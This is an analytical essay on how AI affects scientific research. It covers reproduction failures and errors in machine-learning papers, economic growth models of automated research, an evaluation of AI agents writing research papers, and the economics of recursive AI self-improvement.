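More papers would be welcome if readers could trust them. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that researchers at SAI Labs tested 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. AI agents extracted the main claims from each paper, downloaded the supporting files and reran the experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five claims the agents could test, only 34 had more than two claims reproduced, and only eight had more than 80 per cent of their claims reproduced.

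A claim may still be true after a failure here, because files may have been missing, the experiment may have needed too much computing, or the agent may have made a mistake. But the conference had singled out these papers, and rerunning an experiment in this field often takes only a computer. Few readers of a paper on mice or patients could try to rerun its experiments.

Errors also seem to be getting more common. Qazinform describes a study led by Stanford researchers that used an AI tool to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers from another large AI conference, NeurIPS. The tool found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Such tools miss some errors and flag some correct results as wrong, so the trend is more informative than the totals, though longer papers could explain part of the rise.

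The same kind of tool can help authors before they publish. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to the 2026 machine-learning conference, 35 per cent said that a Google checking tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31 per cent said that it had prompted them to run more experiments. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth relays a comparison between adding AI to science and adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth. If the delay in science comes from checking, AI can reduce it as well as add to it.

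### Mining an unreliable literature

Errors do more damage to a program that combines papers than to a person who reads one. In the ABC model, the conclusion depends on two published claims, one linking A to B and the other linking B to C. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, both are right 81 per cent of the time. If the chance is 70 per cent, that falls to 49 per cent. Even when both claims are right, the conclusion may not follow from them.

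A program that looks for surprising connections may also pick out errors. A false claim can link two unrelated things, and because no other paper mentions the link, the program marks it as new. Suppose a literature contains 10,000 claims, 5 per cent of them false, and that one in 100 true claims and one in ten false claims point to an unnoticed connection. The program then finds 95 connections based on true claims and 50 based on false ones, so more than a third of its discoveries are worthless even though only 5 per cent of the claims were false.

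Several lines of evidence are more persuasive than one only if they are independent. Swanson's eleven links between magnesium and migraine made a stronger case than a single link would have. But if ten articles repeat the figure of 44 per cent from the disowned paper, a program that counts how often two terms occur together will count them as ten pieces of evidence. If a knowledge graph records the source of each link, its maintainers can at least remove the links that came from a withdrawn paper. A language model keeps no such record, so its developers can't easily remove a claim it has learned.

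AI models can sometimes reveal these errors. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using one to predict the boiling points of molecules when he noticed that its predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database. Qazinform reports that he first assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found that the database was wrong, partly because it included inaccurate measurements copied from studies about a century old.

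That worked because similar molecules tend to have similar boiling points, so a wrong value stands out against many right ones. A single report that a drug lowers a certain protein may have no similar results to check it against, and then the only way to find out whether it is true is to repeat the experiment.

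## What economic models predict for automated research

Economists have modeled what happens to research when some of its steps become cheap and others do not. Repeating an experiment, for example, costs about the same whether a person or a machine proposed it. The models are too simple to forecast what AI will do, but they help identify the facts a forecast would depend on.

### More pairs than anyone can examine

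The earliest of these models, from Weitzman (1998), *Recombinant growth*, treats each new idea as a combination of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. His example was Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found a filament that worked, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts. Researchers can then combine each successful new idea with others.

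The number of possible pairs depends on the number of ideas:

pairs = number of ideas × (number of ideas − 1) ÷ 2

A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs. Suppose researchers can examine 50,000 pairs a year, and one in a thousand yields a new idea. In the first year they find 50 new ideas, which brings the total to 1,050 ideas and 550,725 pairs. They have examined 50,000 pairs but added 51,225, and the next year they add 53,725. The backlog keeps growing, so the pace of discovery depends on how many pairs researchers can examine and how well they choose them. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit to growth is our ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

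In this example, researchers already have ten years' worth of pairs, so a machine that only suggests more would not help. If a machine picked better pairs, so that one in a hundred worked, the same researchers would find 500 ideas a year instead of 50.

### Better access and better guesses

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, turned this into an equation with a place for AI. They let a combination include any number of ideas, so a researcher who can draw on 10 ideas has 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. Their model has three parts:

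ideas one researcher can draw on = A^φ

possible combinations, Z = 2^(A^φ)

new ideas a year = c × R^λ × (Z^θ − 1) ÷ θ

A is the total stock of knowledge, R is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower.

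AI can change the other two exponents. The first, φ, measures access to knowledge. It is below 1, so each researcher can draw on a shrinking share of what is known. This is one way to model the burden of knowledge. Better search tools would raise φ. The second, θ, measures how well having more combinations to choose from leads to discoveries. Tools that predict which combinations will work would raise θ. When θ is 0, the last part of the equation becomes the natural logarithm of Z, and the model reduces to the one Charles Jones used in 1995.

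The table shows the value of that last part for two levels of access and two levels of prediction. The numbers are only illustrations.

| | Researcher can draw on 10 ideas | Researcher can draw on 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Poor prediction (θ = 0) | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Good prediction (θ = 0.5) | 62 | 2,046 |

Doubling the ideas within reach creates a thousand times as many combinations, but it only doubles discoveries if prediction is poor, compared with a 33-fold increase if prediction is good. An AI system that reads everything but judges ideas badly would therefore add much less than the amount it reads suggests. In 2024, the best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tried did little better than chance.

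The equation has no separate term for testing. In another working paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model innovation in fields such as drug discovery as a costly search with several stages. They find that better prediction can either raise or lower the demand for tests.

Suppose a company has 100 compounds, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, and each costs $1 million to test. An AI program then sorts them into 20 with a 20 per cent chance and 80 with a 1.25 per cent chance. If a working drug is worth $10 million, the sorting raises the number of compounds worth testing from zero to 20. If a working drug is worth $40 million, the number falls from 100 to 20. AI could therefore lead some laboratories to run more tests and others to run fewer.

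Agrawal, McHale and Oettl now describe AI as a tool that helps scientists search, not as a replacement for them. Their *AI in Science* (2026) finds that the returns to AI differ between stages of research. Design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, help a great deal, while tools for finding good questions help in subtler ways. Oettl's *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) traces economists' disagreements about AI and discovery to their assumptions about how research produces knowledge.

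### The tasks that remain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) instead assumed that research consists of many tasks, and asked what happens as machines take over some of them. Benjamin Jones had proposed the burden of knowledge, and Charles Jones worked with Bloom on research productivity.

In a weak link model, every task is essential, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The scarcest tasks therefore limit total output. For example, a laboratory with a million hypotheses and one working microscope can test only as many as the microscope allows.

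The simplest case assumes that each project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, with 80 days of reading, coding and analysis and 20 days of experiments. If AI does the first 80 days' work instantly and for nothing, the same people can finish five projects in the time that one used to take:

greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ share of work not automated = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

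If AI does those 80 days of work ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. The project's overall speed-up can't exceed five, however good AI becomes at its part of the work.

If research productivity halves every 13 years, it falls to a fifth of its starting level in about 30 years. The fivefold gain from making 80 per cent of research free, though very large, would therefore offset only about 30 years of the long-run decline. At the slower rate between the 1980s and the 2000s, when productivity halved about every 26 years, it would offset about 60 years.

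Aghion and colleagues show that if ideas get harder to find, automating a fixed share of tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Growth speeds up at first, which uses up the easier ideas sooner, then slows to its old rate. In the 13-year example, technology ends up about 30 years ahead of where it would have been, which does not mean growth is faster for 30 years. At 1.5 per cent growth a year, a 30-year lead makes the economy's productivity about 56 per cent higher.

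The fivefold limit also depends on the fixed proportions. A laboratory with unlimited simulations might need fewer experiments for each discovery. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 0 when proportions are fixed. If it is 0.5, the equation that Aghion and colleagues use gives a 25-fold limit for the same 80 per cent, because abundant work can partly replace scarce work. Their general conclusion about growth holds for any elasticity below 1.

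At an elasticity of exactly 1, by contrast, automating part of research can raise growth permanently, and growth can even become explosive before machines can do everything. Whether the remaining tasks limit research therefore depends on how well AI's work can substitute for them. Today AI can hardly substitute for a drug trial, but it may substitute quite well for the work of choosing which of a hundred compounds to put in one.

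Laboratory work also requires physical work as well as intelligence. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) asks what would happen if machines could do every human task more cheaply. In his scenario, AI does the cognitive tasks, and AI with advanced robots does the physical ones. A company could have AI that does the cognitive tasks years before it has the robots.

### When automation continues

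Automation may exceed 80 per cent, and each further increase has a larger effect than the one before. The table assumes fixed proportions and research productivity that halves every 13 years.

| Share of work that AI makes free | Greatest speed-up | Years of decline offset |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 30 |
| 90% | 10 times | 43 |
| 95% | 20 times | 56 |
| 99% | 100 times | 86 |

As machines take over more research tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on the few that remain. Raising the automated share of tasks from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the speed-up, and raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it again. If machines automated a little over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the gain would offset the halving of research productivity every 13 years for as long as automation continued, with no additional researchers.

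Aghion and colleagues find that continuing automation can raise long-run growth, though a single round can't. But they assume the pace of automation rather than explain it. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case the share automated each year would fall and growth would slow again.

If machines could do every task in research, growth might become explosive. More ideas would make the economy richer, a richer economy would build more machines, and the machines would find more ideas. In the model, growth explodes if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier overall, and slows down if it makes them harder.

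In this model, growth can explode only if the number Bloom and colleagues used to measure how quickly research gets harder is below 1. They found about 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the whole economy, so chips meet the condition but the economy as a whole does not. Those estimates come from research by people, though, and may partly reflect difficulties that only people face.

Aghion and colleagues also raise objections that apply even to a very intelligent machine. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. If energy is essential and its production is hard to improve, faster thinking will eventually add little to growth.

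Another objection is about incentives. If each invention is replaced almost immediately, a company earns little from it and has less reason to pay people for the steps of research that machines can't do. In one version of the model, innovation dwindles as a result.

### If a machine has read everything

Benjamin Jones's battery designers needed longer training or more colleagues as the number of textbooks grew, but an AI system that had mastered all 24 textbooks would need neither. Aghion and colleagues accept this argument. They say the burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human cognition and may not restrain an AI that can understand much more of what is known.

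They contrast this with *fishing out*, in which researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. AI may be a better fisherman, they write, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". An AI that has learned everything about batteries still has to find a better material than any that chemists have already tried.

The effect of removing the burden therefore depends on how much of the decline the burden caused. Suppose a field's research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its original level over 26 years, with longer training and larger teams accounting for one halving and harder problems for the other. An AI without the burden would bring productivity back to half its original level. Productivity would then halve every 26 years instead of every 13, because harder problems would be the only remaining cause of decline.

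If the burden of knowledge caused only a tenth of the decline in research productivity, the gain would be small. Jones's evidence does not show the actual share, which may be one of the most useful unknowns for judging what AI can do for science.

Access to knowledge also doesn't ensure that an AI system uses it well. Kosmos reads far more papers in a run than any scientist could, but it was least reliable when it combined findings from those papers with its own data analysis. People who check such a system's conclusions still need to know the field, so some of the burden moves from finding ideas to checking them.

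### Unlimited researchers

The economist and blogger Noah Smith makes the optimistic case in an October 2026 post, *A golden age of science is coming*. He argues that AI removes the most important limit on science, the number of scientists. Falling birth rates make that limit tighter. If an AI agent can work as a researcher, anyone can add researchers by building more chips and data centres, and train them very quickly.

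Smith also cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that less able recruits lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent. Copies of an AI model would avoid this problem because every copy is equally able. But even a 53 per cent fall in ability would only roughly halve output per researcher, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured a 41-fold fall for the whole American economy since the 1930s. The two estimates may not cover the same period, but replacing less able recruits with AI would recover only a small part of a fall that large.

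Smith's stronger argument is that even if each AI agent were no better than today's average scientist, a million of them could work on many questions at once. He isn't sure that large groups of agents would solve any single problem much faster, and he accepts that AI may eventually face diminishing returns. He still expects the next few decades to be an amazing time for science.

The weak-link model suggests that this argument holds better in mathematics than in laboratory science. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so more agents should produce more proofs until there are too few people to read them. In a laboratory that can run 400 experiments a month, doubling the number of agents doubles the number of proposals but not the number of experiments. The extra agents can help only by choosing better experiments, analysing old data, or designing cheaper tests. Laboratory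 work was also the slow part of Google and Molecule.one's search for a new reaction.

Agents could themselves run many of the experiments that need only computers. Machine learning is the clearest example, so it should be one of the first fields in which agents replace researchers. If they can't yet replace them there, the remaining obstacle is probably judgement.

### Good engineering and two rejected papers

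Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They persuaded the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers, both submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, to share their central research questions. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Because the findings were not yet public, the agent couldn't look them up or remember them from training.

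Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, and web access. One question was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

| Score from the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
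| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The authors clearly rejected both papers. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas had failed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

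The agents had other AI tools review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. Many of the reviews described problems that the human graders later raised too. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments, and finished with more than half their budget for the model unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in software designed for it, had nearly all the same faults.

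In this test, AI criticism was often right, but the agents were unable to act on it. This differs from earlier studies of machine ideas, where the weakness was poor judging. It also makes it less likely that adding more reviewing agents would have produced better papers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach, which they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases but think the papers were too poor for bias to have changed the verdict. They plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

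The agents may have been useful despite the rejections. In a weak-link model, a project that lacks one essential task produces nothing, however well the agents do the rest. A researcher who chose the experiments and left the coding to an agent might have worked several times as fast. The study did not test this arrangement, which is more common in practice.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research differs from other fields because better algorithms make better AI, which may then find still better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing. Automating all AI research would not cause this acceleration if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

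The condition multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort had both been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures how able a model is by combining results from many tests into one score. Algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient raise a model's score by about 6.5 points. To keep the loop going, that increase must make research 2.7 times as productive, which is a gain of about 15 per cent for each point.

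The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. In a survey for a later model, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

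Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because the staff were estimating their own productivity and people are only one input to AI research, alongside computing for experiments. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain, because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates from 2.5 to 10 times. If the true figure were 10 and research effort still tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. If the figure were 2.5, the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. Their finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a best guess that a single better measurement could overturn.

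They also think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of researchers. Models from 2025 won half the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. A company's own comparison is weaker evidence than an outside test, and the poor decisions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence against the loop getting stronger.

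The loop might not close if better algorithms work only with more computing power for training, or if agents run out of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI laboratories was inconclusive. Whether the fivefold limit applies to research in general depends on the same unknown.

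AI might also speed up only some parts of its own development. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a calculation that agents can make far more efficient, and half from a process they can't improve. Progress would be fast until the calculation cost almost nothing. By then the total cost would have almost halved, and further work on the calculation would barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

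*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop of AI self-improvement by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It concludes that the speed of progress alone is not enough to tell whether the loop sustains itself. Progress can be rapid because companies are spending more, even if the loop is weak, and it can still look ordinary when the loop has just become strong enough to sustain itself. The steady trends that METR found in most public records of algorithms are therefore only weak evidence against an approaching acceleration. Companies could also make the field as a whole self-sustaining by sharing improvements, even if none of them could do so alone.

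A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread quickly to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues think it would come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They can imagine AI solving famous mathematical problems while progress in messier fields remains slow. But if AI agents became very good at improving algorithms, they might discover a way for machines to learn from much less data, which would help in every field.
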